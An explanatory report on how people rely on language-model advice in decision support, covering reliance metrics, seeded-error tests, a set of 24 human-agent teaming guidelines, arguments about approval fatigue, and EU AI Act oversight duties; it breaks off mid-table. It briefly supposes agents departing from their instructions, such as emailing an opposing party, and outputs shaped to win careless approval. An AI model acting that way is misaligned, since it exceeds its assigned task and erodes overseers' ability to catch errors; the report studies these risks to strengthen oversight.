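# Human-machine teaming guidelines for generative AI in decision support: what they require of users and how they are tested

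## Terms and measures for judging how people rely on a model

Decision support is the use of a system to inform or recommend a decision that a person makes and is responsible for. For most of its history, it relied on narrow systems, such as an alarm in a control room or a score that estimates whether a borrower will repay. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers in ordinary language, support a much wider range of tasks. They draft letters and reports, summarize long records and propose what to do next. People in hospitals, armed forces, police departments and law firms use them for some of this work, though the doctor, officer or lawyer still signs the result.

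Researchers often use the term human-machine teaming when people and an AI system do interdependent parts of one task. The term does not imply that the two are equals, and only the people can answer for the outcome. Teaming guidelines set out what those people and the organisations around them must do so that human judgement still affects decisions. They often require a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before an output takes effect. This requirement does not ensure that approvals are sound, because a person who approves everything meets it as fully as one who catches every mistake. Telling the two apart requires comparing the model's advice, the person's action and the right answer. The terms for that comparison come largely from research on pilots and plant operators, and they fit language models well in some respects and badly in others.

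### What the person has to check

A model's recommendation is a proposed answer, such as a diagnosis, a dose or, in military planning, a course of action (one way of carrying out a commander's intent). The person can compare it with their own answer if they have formed one, but someone who reads the recommendation first may never form their own.

People use a summary in place of a record they have not read, or have not read recently. They can check a sentence in the summary by finding its source in the record, but to check that nothing important is missing they have to read the whole record, which takes up the time the summary should have saved. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that turn spoken consultations into clinical notes, adds that omissions may also be hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent, whereas an ordinary mistake appears in the text.

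A draft goes out under the person's name, so every sentence they leave in counts as theirs. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review sometimes takes more time than the draft saves, which gives a busy physician a reason to check less. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians and compared AI-written replies with real ones. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply.

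### Automation bias and its history

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this kind of problem for process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation gets harder as the automation improves, because manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge that a person rarely has to retrieve. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than average. Monitoring the automation is also hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making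 operators keep a log, the classic remedy, does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection applies almost unchanged to language models. An automatic system is used because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task", since a person whose judgement was not good enough to make the decision has little basis for choosing which of the machine's decisions to accept. The argument is strongest where the machine is better at every part of the work and too fast or too obscure to follow. It is weaker where the person has information that the machine lacks, as a clinician with the patient in the room often does.

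Later research supported much of this. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field, describes the lumberjack effect. More automation improves results when all is well, but people come to depend on it, and results may be worse when it fails. The review's aviation example is a system in US Air Force fighters that takes over the controls when the plane is about to crash into the ground. The system has saved several lives but may also make pilots more complacent.

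Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types, according to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as when a physician prescribes a wrong dose because the model suggested it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a physician overlooks an allergy that the model's summary left out.

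People can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called this disuse, as distinct from misuse, which is relying on automation too much. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which often arise because nobody considered how rare the condition was when setting the alarm. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 signals a real fault, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 5% of normal readings. Operators will hear about 50 false alarms for each true one and will reasonably learn to ignore the device. Parasuraman and Riley also held organisations partly responsible, and used the term "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for its effects on the people who work with it.

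*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each type of user failure. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers, so the mills missed the benefits of using them.

Current work mostly uses the terms over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice or text, and under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Any measure of it has to account for both errors, since a person can avoid under-reliance by accepting everything, or over-reliance by rejecting everything.

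### Four outcomes and two ratios

Where advice is simply right or wrong, and the person simply takes it or leaves it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies and found that about ten scored people in this way. The grid doesn't record what the person would have decided alone. A radiologist who agrees with a correct model may have relied on it or reached the same conclusion independently, and one who agrees with a wrong model may have been wrong before seeing its advice.

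Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, filled this gap by asking each person to decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. When the first decision matches the advice, there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves, so the researchers exclude those cases and calculate two ratios from the rest.

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, received right advice and switched to it) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong and received right advice)

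Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, received wrong advice and held out against it) ÷ (all cases where the person was right and received wrong advice)

Both run from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

Suppose that a person works through 100 cases with a model that is right in 80 of them.

| Person's first answer | Model's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
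|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 |

The person begins with 67 right answers (55 + 12) and ends with 81 (55 + 20 + 6), assuming they keep their first answer whenever the model agrees with it. Relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 0.5.

Judged by accuracy, the pair succeeds, getting 14 more cases right than the person alone and one more than the model alone. This is called complementarity, where person and model together do better than either alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the pair beats the model when the person gains more right answers by rejecting wrong advice than they miss by rejecting right advice. Here the person gains 0.5 × 12 = 6 right answers and misses (1 − 0.8) × 25 = 5.

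The same figures look worse if the person is there to catch the model's errors. In 12 cases the person had a sound objection to bad advice, and in six of them the person dropped it. Holding out in all 12 would have raised the total from 81 to 87. Schemmer and colleagues see a major ethical difference between someone who abandons a right answer on a model's advice and someone who would have been wrong anyway. An organisation that justifies using a model by pointing to the human in the loop should probably give more weight to the 0.5 than to the 81.

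Cruder scores do not show this. The person's final answer matches the advice in 89 of 100 cases, but that figure does not show who was right. The person switches in 26 of the 37 disagreements. Another person could also switch 26 times by following wrong advice in all 12 cases and right advice in only 14 of 25, and would finish with 69 right answers. The four-outcome grid would count 14 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong as over-reliance by the first person, although in eight of those 14 the advice changed nothing.

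Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, 16 reviews each, and chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half. People who saw only the model's verdict switched to right advice in 30% of the cases when their first answer was wrong (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 72% (relative self-reliance). Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. A second group also saw which words had counted most towards the verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while their relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69%.

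A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), gives a clearer reason to report separate scores. Explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Someone who read only the combined score could easily have concluded that explanations help people spot errors.

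The ratios also have weaknesses. Asking people to decide before they see the advice changes the task, because it is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think before accepting advice. Schemmer and colleagues concede that it may reduce over-reliance and may also anchor people to their first answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of this kind and 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so the published figures may not carry over to professionals who see the advice straight away. A better model also makes fewer errors for people to resist, and with only 12 such cases, a single one moves relative self-reliance by eight percentage points. Finally, people can reject only the wrong advice if the model's errors follow some pattern. If the errors are random, people do best to follow either their own judgment or the model's, whichever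 is right more often.

### Why trust questionnaires do not measure reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so asking users whether they trust a tool does not measure their reliance on it, though many organisations would find it easier. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A person can have one without the other. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a customer may distrust the adviser at the bank and still decide that the advice is the best available.

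People's stated willingness to rely on an AI system only partly predicts how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so participants' questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether participants were right to rely on the system, because that depends on whether the advice was good.

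The hotel-review experiment shows how a trust score can mislead. Participants who trusted the model more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they followed more of its correct advice and more of its incorrect advice, though both effects were small. Higher trust could therefore accompany better or worse decisions, depending on how often the model is wrong. Explanations raised relative AI reliance without raising trust. Trust averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a study that measured only trust would have found no effect.

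Self-reports of checking are open to the same doubt. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of healthcare professionals, found that users reported verifying an average of about 70% of the clinical text that generative AI drafted for them, and that those with higher trust verified less. Experienced users may read the risky passages closely and skim the rest, or they may have grown complacent. The survey could not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not establish that any unchecked text reached a patient's record unchanged. Questionnaires can still give clues to why people behave as they do, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used subjective ratings alongside behavioural measures.

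### Measuring reliance on free text

The grid and the ratios assume that a person says yes or no to a single answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why this assumption fails for language models. A user may keep one paragraph of a draft and delete the next, or agree with an argument but reject the recommendation it supports. Users also interact with a model over many turns, so there may be no single moment of decision, and an early suggestion can affect how everything that follows is framed. For some requests, such as career advice, there may be no right answer to score against.

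Edit distance is a simple measure that counts the changes needed to turn the model's draft into the text the person finally used. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a version scaled for length, among other measures. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, edit distance and message length are widely used in studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Edit distance shows how much a person changed, but not whether the changes mattered. Much of clinicians' editing concerns form. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that they turned paragraphs into lists, moved a patient's history under another heading and merged duplicated text. Such edits can change a note a great deal without correcting a false statement in it, and an important correction, such as changing a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg, can take a single keystroke.

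A scoring rubric is used to grade content instead. It is a list, written in advance, of what a good text must and must not contain, with points for each item. Experts mark the finished text against this list, ideally without knowing whether the writer had a model's help. A text that is half right earns half the points. Participants often write about vignettes, which are short written cases that stand in for a real patient or situation, as in the trials with physicians in Pakistan. Because the rubric applies only to the finished text, a high score may only mean that the model wrote a good draft that nobody checked.

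A seeded error is a mistake that a tester deliberately places in a model's output to see whether users catch it. Because the tester knows where every error is, the share that users correct directly measures how well they avoid relying on incorrect output.

A test's results depend heavily on which errors the tester plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them, but the lessons for test design apply to people too. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, information Litvak had deleted, so a test with only false statements would have hidden this weakness. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system could have scored 100 by objecting to every sentence. A test of human users therefore also needs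 sound passages, and a count of how many of them people wrongly change. It is also unknown whether the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

The effect of a false claim can depend on whether it reassures or raises an alarm. Liu and Gao had language models audit computer code for security flaws and gave them false notes about it. False assurances that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. A test with only false alarms would therefore have made the models look robust. The experiment does not show whether people respond the same way.

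Errors that models make on their own are more realistic than planted ones, but much scarcer. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a 2025 study, reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. For the omissions, the researchers checked the notes that the physicians had written without the model and found the same item missing in 21 of 36. This comparison serves the same purpose as the first, unaided decision in the two-step experiments. Without it, the omissions would be attributed to the model even though physicians often leave out the same details.

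Evidence on which errors users miss in ordinary use is suggestive at best. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Clinicians therefore seem to have picked the better drafts, though they may also have used drafts mainly for simpler messages. A few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. For example, failure to direct a patient to more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more frequent, a difference of one or two messages among the 132.

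## Twenty-four guidelines for teams of people and language-model agents

Guidelines for human-machine teams began as advice to developers. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, because developers rarely used the large published literature on teaming when they designed real systems. The guide condenses that literature into ten themes and a list of general requirements, which developers adapt to a particular system after interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. Two of the themes bear directly on decision support. Directability means that people can stop, redirect or override the automation, since they are "ultimately accountable" for how the system performs. Calibrated trust means that users can tell when to rely on the automation, so it should show its sources,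 limits and uncertainty.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft, reduced 168 candidate guidelines to 18 for designers of products such as voice assistants and email filters. When 49 practitioners looked for examples in 20 products, they found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. An early draft included guidelines to let users know when to take control and to fall back to a human where appropriate. The researchers found few products that did either, so they merged both into a broader guideline about limiting the service when the system is unsure what the user wants. That is reasonable for a music recommender, but handing control to a person is central to decision support.

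Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argued in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* that guidelines of this kind suited systems that sort things into classes. A generative model produces text or images, and its output can vary for the same request. The IBM team proposed six principles, each with four strategies. One strategy, a form of cognitive forcing, is to reduce over-reliance by slowing users down at key decision points. When 18 practitioners tried an earlier version of the principles on nine applications, four of them, all looking at image or music generators, judged the principle on trust and reliance irrelevant.

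A designer can act on any of these three sets, but they contain little that a user or an employer can act on. Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, tried to fill that gap for agents, language models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. Their paper won the Best Paper Award at AAMAS 2026, an international conference on autonomous agents, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2026 best paper award winners* (2026).

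### From 481 recommendations to 24 guidelines

Yurrita and colleagues began with a workshop for 15 experts on human-AI teaming. The experts watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, and turned older guidelines into requirements for a version better suited to teamwork. For example, they said that an agent should check with the user if it is unsure whether a product is gluten-free, and that it should not make payments or change files by itself. They also noticed that the older guidelines dealt mostly with the AI. They wanted the new ones to cover the human members too, to treat people and agents separately because the relation between them is unequal, and to follow a team over time.

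In July 2025 the researchers searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, and found 241 papers. They kept the 93 that reported empirical work on people communicating with a model or agent in ordinary language. Operator had appeared only that January and research on agent teams was scarce, so they included work on language models in general. They took 481 design recommendations from the 93 papers, many of them overlapping. Where a paper made no recommendation, they derived one from its results. For example, they turned a qualitative finding that AI characters should have emotional intelligence into a recommendation to build it in.

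The researchers then grouped the recommendations by similarity, by who could best act on them and by stage of teamwork, which left 27 guidelines. This procedure did not account for the strength of the evidence, so a guideline could rest on a controlled experiment or on a few interviews. After the evaluation, the researchers merged three overlapping pairs, reducing the number to 24.

The stages come from two models of how human teams work. A team first organises itself and builds a shared understanding of the task. During active collaboration, it alternates between planning or evaluating the work and carrying it out, and then it finishes. Throughout, the team keeps learning and deals with emotions and relationships among its members, which is called affect management.

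| Stage | Guidelines, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Early stages | Plan teams around the organisation's needs; choose a suitable way to interact; make agents modular; fit agents into existing infrastructure; tell teammates about capabilities and limitations; adapt to the person; provide AI training; customise the agent for the task |
| Active collaboration, planning and evaluating | Break down the task together; provide data sources, uncertainty indicators and feedback channels; use prompting to verify output |
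| Active collaboration, carrying out the work | Communicate plainly and with a focus on action; match the agent's proactive behaviour to the team's style; share initiative on interdependent tasks; make execution transparent; correct agents that stray from team goals |
| Completion | Be open about the model's involvement; document what the team learned |
| Continuous learning | Learn from past interactions and feedback; allow for changes in people's knowledge and in the system; audit teams periodically |
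| Affect management | Evaluate the effects of personality and embodiment; adapt to emotional needs when appropriate; help people manage relationships in the team |

Each guideline is addressed to one or more of the following: the agent, the person working with it, the team designer and the organisation. Developers can steer the agent through training or standing instructions, if it can follow them. The team designer is the counterpart of a manager in a human team, though in practice developers and a project manager may share the role. The guidelines don't address the company that trained the underlying model, because Yurrita and colleagues treat the model as ready-made, for organisations to obtain and adapt.

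### What users and employers have to do

The user's most direct duty is to verify output through prompting. A lawyer might ask the agent for the passage behind each claim in a draft, or for facts in the file that count against its recommendation. These prompts are useful when they lead to something the lawyer can read outside the model, such as the passage itself. If the lawyer only asks whether the draft is correct, the answer comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. Prompting is also a poor way to catch omissions, because an agent that left an allergy out of a patient summary may leave it out again when asked what is missing.

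The user must also correct an agent that strays from the team's goals. If an agent that is supposed to summarise a contract dispute starts drafting a settlement offer, the user has to know the goal, see what the agent is doing and be able to stop it in time. The guideline on transparent execution helps the user see what the agent is doing. Stopping it in time is harder, because a user who follows every step has delegated very little, but by the end the agent may already have emailed the other side. Some workshop participants accepted that control would pass back and forth even with a person in charge overall, and Yurrita and colleagues concluded that handovers need care.

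Much of this depends on the employer. Yurrita and colleagues expect users to be able to verify output through prompting if the organisation has trained them to write effective prompts. Two trials with physicians in Pakistan tested whether training improves decisions. The organisation should also audit its teams periodically. This brings in someone who is not in the middle of the task, but the guideline doesn't specify how often to audit or what to count. Audits also need records. One expert who later reviewed the guidelines thought a database of failures would be really useful, but added that people "tend to write really bad documentation." Another pointed out that a real organisation has a procurement department, innovation teams and unions, so a duty on "the organisation" still has to be assigned to someone within it. EU law also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

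### Turning three guidelines into audit criteria

Most of the 24 guidelines are worded too generally for a team to pass or fail. The criteria below, which Yurrita and colleagues do not propose, are this report's illustration of how an auditor could measure three of them. The thresholds are examples, and an organisation would have to set its own according to the harm an error could do.

| Guideline | Test | Example of a pass |
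|---|---|---|
| Use prompting to verify output | Plant 40 errors, half of them omissions, in drafts that users review during normal work, and intercept any that survive | Users correct at least 32 errors and wrongly change no more than 5% of a sample of sound passages |
| Correct agents that stray from team goals | Run 40 tasks in a test environment and have the agent depart from its instructions in 20 | Users stop at least 18 of the 20 before an irreversible action and needlessly stop no more than two of the rest |
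| Audit teams periodically | Each quarter, have an expert redo 50 approved cases from the original records without seeing the agent's output | No more than one approved output has a serious error, and managers deal with its cause before the next audit |

The first test counts the seeded errors that users correct, however they find them, so users could pass by reading carefully without ever writing a prompt. To find out whether prompting helps, an auditor would need a second group that reviews the same drafts without prompting. In the second test, users know they are in a test environment and may be unusually alert, so the result is probably a best case.

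Samples of this size also leave a lot of uncertainty. If users catch 32 of 40 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. If an audit finds no serious errors in 50 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. Larger samples would narrow these ranges, but redoing a case from the original records may take as much work as the agent saved on it.

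### How the experts rated the guidelines

Yurrita and colleagues evaluated their set with ten more experts, mostly specialists in language technology or human-computer interaction, whom they found through their own networks. Five filled in an hour-long survey, and the other five talked through a revised version in hour-long sessions. The researchers discarded one survey because the answers got worse partway through, possibly from fatigue. Each expert read about something going wrong between a person and an assistant for health, coding, legal work or travel. They then used the guidelines to think of actions that could have prevented it, and rated each group of guidelines for relevance and clarity.

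The guidelines suited the workplace scenarios better than the consumer ones. In the sessions, experts considered every group of guidelines relevant to the coding and legal assistants, with only minor doubts. For the travel assistant, experts in the survey or the sessions rated the groups on strategy, coordination, completion and affect management as not relevant, and the health assistant also raised doubts. "Who is the team here?" one expert asked about the travel case. The guidelines are written for people who work together repeatedly, whereas someone booking a trip uses the assistant once. This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is limited, with nine usable responses across four scenarios, or little more than two people per scenario.

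Clarity ratings improved from the survey to the sessions, which used revised guidelines. The comments were more informative than the ratings, and three of the changes they led to matter for reliance.

One guideline had called for explanations to help users verify output. The experts thought step-by-step explanations and openness about data sources were appropriate, but feared that they could also lead people to over-rely on the agent, so the researchers changed "explanations" to "information". The hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues gives this fear some support: explanations made people somewhat more likely to switch to right advice but no better at resisting wrong advice. The new wording only partly addresses the experts' worry, because the final guideline asks for data sources. These help users who open them, but may falsely reassure users who only see that sources are provided.

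The duty to customise the agent's behaviour for the task moved from the user to the team designer, because experts thought it might be too demanding for lay people even after training. This is sensible as long as somebody is doing the designer's job, but in a small medical practice that buys an agent off the shelf, the task could easily fall back on the doctor. Users also remain responsible for verifying output through prompting, which takes some of the same skill.

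The third change concerns an agent's perceived competence. The draft aimed to improve it, whereas the final version aims to make it match what the agent can do, which is much closer to appropriate reliance.

In the evaluation, a few academics found the guidelines mostly clear and could think of ways to use them. No one worked with an agent under the guidelines or compared teams with and without them, so the evaluation cannot show whether following them would help a team catch more errors or make better decisions. Yurrita and colleagues call the set a starting point that still needs testing in real organisations.

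### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer," and they doubt that a person can keep up the role that such guidelines assume.

Part of the argument is that agents strain their users' attention. While pursuing their own goal, users must also approve actions, judge whether each step is safe and keep track of a plan that may change. The agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. After enough requests for permission, people stop looking closely at what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The argument also extends Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use. Newcomers who delegate a task from the start may never learn it well enough to notice when the agent is wrong.

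The last part concerns training, in which developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own in their position paper. Decades of research on automation support the claim about attention, and the paper also cites a newer study in which experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper's evidence for lasting harm from language models includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity in essay writers, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence. They present the training loop as a possibility. The remedy depends on whether users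 have lost skill or simply have too much to review. Fewer, better-chosen approvals would help an overloaded expert but would not restore lost knowledge.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that a tired user will not read those closely either. The third is that well-aligned models will need less supervision. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that organisations need oversight now. The first reply seems the weakest, since its evidence about users comes mainly from users'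 own accounts and the same early study of brain activity.

The 24 guidelines partly address this argument. Like the guidelines, Mitchell and colleagues recommend training and audits, and an audit works even when the user's attention has failed. But several of their other remedies have no clear counterpart among the 24. As worded, the guidelines don't require users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, do some of the work unaided, or take breaks from reviewing. They also don't prevent people who benefit from an approval from granting it, and they omit the friction that Weisz and colleagues recommended in 2024.

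Some of the guidelines could add to the problem, because transparent execution gives users more to read and shared initiative may interrupt them more often. A team designer could limit both by deciding in advance which actions need approval and having the agent present related actions together, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

They propose tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers overrule the agent, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that the measures may stop working once they become targets. A reviewer who knows that short reviews attract attention can leave the document open without reading it. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors is harder to game, and an organisation could include such tests in its periodic audits.

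The sharpest conflict is over learning from feedback. One of the 24 guidelines is that the person and agent learn from each other's past interactions and feedback. If the person has been approving work carelessly, the agent will learn from those approvals. Mitchell and colleagues would use people's preferences in training only if someone checks the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. The periodic audit is the guideline most likely to provide such a measure.

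## Human oversight as a legal duty in the EU AI Act

The guidelines of Yurrita and colleagues are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some similar duties binding for systems it classes as high-risk, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses it to assign suitable people to do so. Article 4 sets a weaker duty, to help staff learn about AI, which also covers other systems.

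In July 2026 the EU postponed the first two duties without changing their wording, so nobody has to comply with them before December 2027.

### What overseers must be able to do

The Act calls the supplier of an AI system the provider and the organisation using it the deployer. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

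The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a system that assesses benefit claims could design it to hide each recommendation until the official has recorded a view, or tell the agency to have a second official recheck a sample.

The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Act.

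| Overseers must be able to | Example for an official assessing benefit claims |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Knows that the model often misreads handwritten letters, and notices when recommended refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that people tend to accept a fluent recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether "90% confident" refers to the whole claim or to one document |
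| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can grant a claim that the model recommended refusing |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Can halt the model halfway through a batch without losing any claims |

The clause on automation bias applies "in particular" to decision-support systems, which provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. But it only requires that overseers can stay aware of the bias, and an overseer who knows about it may still follow a wrong recommendation.

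None of the five clauses expressly requires overseers to form their own view first or to read the original file. An official could therefore have all five abilities and still miss a doctor's letter that the model's summary left out. The general duty to make oversight effective may well require access to the file, but the article doesn't state this explicitly.

The power to stop an AI system is more useful when the system carries out actions than when it gives advice. Stopping it does not undo the influence of a recommendation that an official has already read.

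Article 14 requires a specific check in only one case, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### What employers have to do

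The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Training alone is therefore not enough, since a well-trained official may have no authority to depart from a recommendation, or may have the authority but only two minutes for each claim. The article doesn't define support, but it presumably includes enough time.

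Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. If the system helps make decisions about people, as in benefit claims, deployers must tell those people that it is being used. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record both recommendations and final decisions, an agency can calculate how often officials disagree with the model, but it can't tell from that rate whether they were right to disagree.

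Under this division of work, officials may review recommendations in worse conditions than those the provider tested. Suppose a provider tests its system with experienced officials who have 20 minutes per claim, and then instructs agencies to have an official review every recommendation. An agency could assign the work to new staff with three minutes per claim and argue that it had followed the instruction, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A careful provider would state in the instructions how much time and experience reviewers need.

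Both articles impose duties on organisations. An employee who approves everything without reading it does not personally breach either one, although employment law or professional rules may still apply.

### The weaker duty of AI literacy

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, including systems that are not high-risk. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the regulation that the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted in July, they must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and how they will use the system. The new text adds that organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

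According to a recital in the June version of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The change does not affect Article 26, so an agency must still find competent overseers for a high-risk system. For other systems, a short course would probably satisfy Article 4 even if staff learned nothing from it.

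### When a general language model counts as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product covered by EU safety law, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A system is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as decisions about hiring, credit or access to education.

Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. Such a system remains high-risk even if an official signs each decision. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change what the system is for.

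An exception covers listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment that a person then makes. A tool that only sorts incoming claims by date would probably qualify, but one that summarises each claimant's file is a harder case because the summary may determine what the official knows. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their health or finances. Providers that rely on the exception must document their reasoning.

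Articles 14 and 26 would not normally apply to drafting an internal memo about office opening hours, because Annex III does not list that use. Article 4 would still apply. Articles 14 and 26 could also apply if the memo recommended which employees to promote, because Annex III covers systems meant for such decisions.

The same model may be able to do both jobs, so its classification depends largely on how the provider presents it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider describes it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Taken literally, this could make a general assistant high-risk even for a customer who only uses it to write memos. However,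 the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

If the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, responsibility can move to the customer. An agency that sets up a general assistant to assess benefit claims has changed the assistant's intended purpose, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to meet Article 14's design requirements as well as its duties as a deployer. Normally the original provider would have to help by supplying documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access. Under the 2026 amendments, it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency would then be responsible for designing oversight of a model it knows little about, which is a good reason not to build a claims assessor on an assistant whose provider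 has ruled out that use.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The July amendments belong to a package known as the digital omnibus. They changed the timetable as follows.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
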